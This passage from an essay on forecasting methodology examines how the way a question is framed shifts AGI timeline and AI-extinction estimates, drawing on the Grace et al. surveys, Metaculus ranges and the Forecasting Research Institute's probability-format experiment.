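Some respondents expect a milestone to arrive after the last year offered in the question, or never. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and read later dates from the curve. If someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40, the fitted curve reaches 50% after about 64 years, 24 years beyond the last date in the question. The respondent never named that date, and a curve of another shape could fit the same answers but give a different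 date.

This hardly affects the 2047 figure, which falls within the 40 years the question covered. It matters more for the 2116 figure, which is 93 years after the survey, because the fixed dates for occupations stopped at 50 years. For the half of the sample who gave probabilities, the curve's shape determined all estimates after 2073.

Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. Because they averaged probabilities, someone who answered "never" added almost nothing to the chance at any date, and it made no difference whether "never" meant a million years or a billion. If they had averaged dates, a single such answer among 1,000 people would have added 100,000 years to the average.

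Forecasting platforms and tournaments face the same problem when they collect a whole probability distribution over a range of dates. Each end of the range can be open, which lets forecasters assign probability beyond it, or closed, which forces them to keep all their probability within that limit.

Suppose the range ends in 2060, and a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2035, 50% by 2042 and 80% by 2060. If the question allows an answer of "after 2060", the remaining 20% goes there. The median stays at 2042, though the forecaster cannot give a date for the 90% point. If the question doesn't allow that answer, the forecaster has to assign the 20% to dates within the range. Scaling up the rest of the distribution turns 40% into 50% and moves the median seven years earlier, to 2035. Putting all of it just before 2060 leaves the median unchanged but adds a surge of probability there that the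 forecaster doesn't believe in.

Scaling up the probability left inside a range of dates uses the same calculation as a cap on required compute. Removing 20% of the probability looks like gaining 0.32 bits of information, but the change comes from whoever set the range and reflects no evidence about AI. A closed lower end is harmless if it is the day the question opens and the event has not yet happened.

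The upper end of a question's range matters less as expected dates get closer. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts for the AGI questions on Metaculus have moved from about 50 years away to about five. A range ending in 2060 would have excluded most of the older forecast but would exclude only the late tail of the newer one.

### Examples of very small odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed 912 college graduates about human extinction. Their median probability that humanity would die out by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

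In a follow-up survey of the same group, the institute showed participants ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million. Grace and colleagues describe the gap as nearly six orders of magnitude.

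Part of the reason is that a small probability has no natural lower limit. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, someone guessing the population of Tanzania can at least rule out a figure as small as Vatican City's, which leaves a range of about five orders of magnitude. No similar reasoning sets a lower limit on the probability of extinction at one in a thousand or one in a billion. The form of the answer sets one instead, because people who think in whole percentages rarely go below 1%. The original 5% is therefore not a neutral baseline either.

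The Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, which readers discussed under its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A reader suggested showing one group the same rare events as percentages and another group the odds of common events, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the rare-event examples, such as lightning and presidents, and how much came from the "1 in X" format.

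The institute also did not run the experiment on the specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) in its 2022 tournament. A staff member expected a smaller effect on them, because most specialists already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, so they were willing to go below 1%. But a reader replied that even if the specialists were a hundred times less sensitive than the public, their estimates could still fall by a factor of 10,000.

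The tournament offers some indirect evidence. In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, four months of discussion with incentives to share good arguments barely changed either side's views, which fits the idea that the participants held settled opinions. But people who resist an opponent's argument may still be swayed by a cue in a question, because they may not notice it.

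The numbers offered in a question affect a median date for AGI less than an estimate of extinction risk, because the median concerns an even chance instead of a tiny one and can't be earlier than today. Estimates of the chance that AGI arrives very soon are more vulnerable. Forecasters asked for the chance of AGI within a year could give very different answers after seeing a list of lottery odds than after a list of coin-toss odds.

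### How large the effects are

In the 2023 survey, changing the form of the question moved the median by 17 years. By comparison, correcting Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress made a difference of 18 years, and Kokotajlo's forecast moved five years later when he replaced an accelerating trend with steady doubling. Sarma and colleagues put framing effects within a single definition of AGI at 10 to 15 years. Changing the definition moved the survey's median by 69 years.

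The 17-year difference may not carry over to forecasts with nearer dates. Asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the wait, and if that ratio holds, a median five years away would move to ten years away. That five-year difference would still be as large as the one from Kokotajlo's choice of curve. If the effect is instead a fixed number of years, it would be much longer than the wait in any short forecast. Grace and colleagues' headline dates are consistent with either possibility.

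Changes over time are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, because repeating a survey's wording keeps most of its biases the same. The median date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Even the 2023 respondents who got the form that tends to produce later dates put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the two conferences in the 2022 sample gave very similar answers to the rest. We can therefore be fairly confident that AI researchers' forecasts moved earlier between the surveys, but much less confident that they expected AI to reach this point in 2047.
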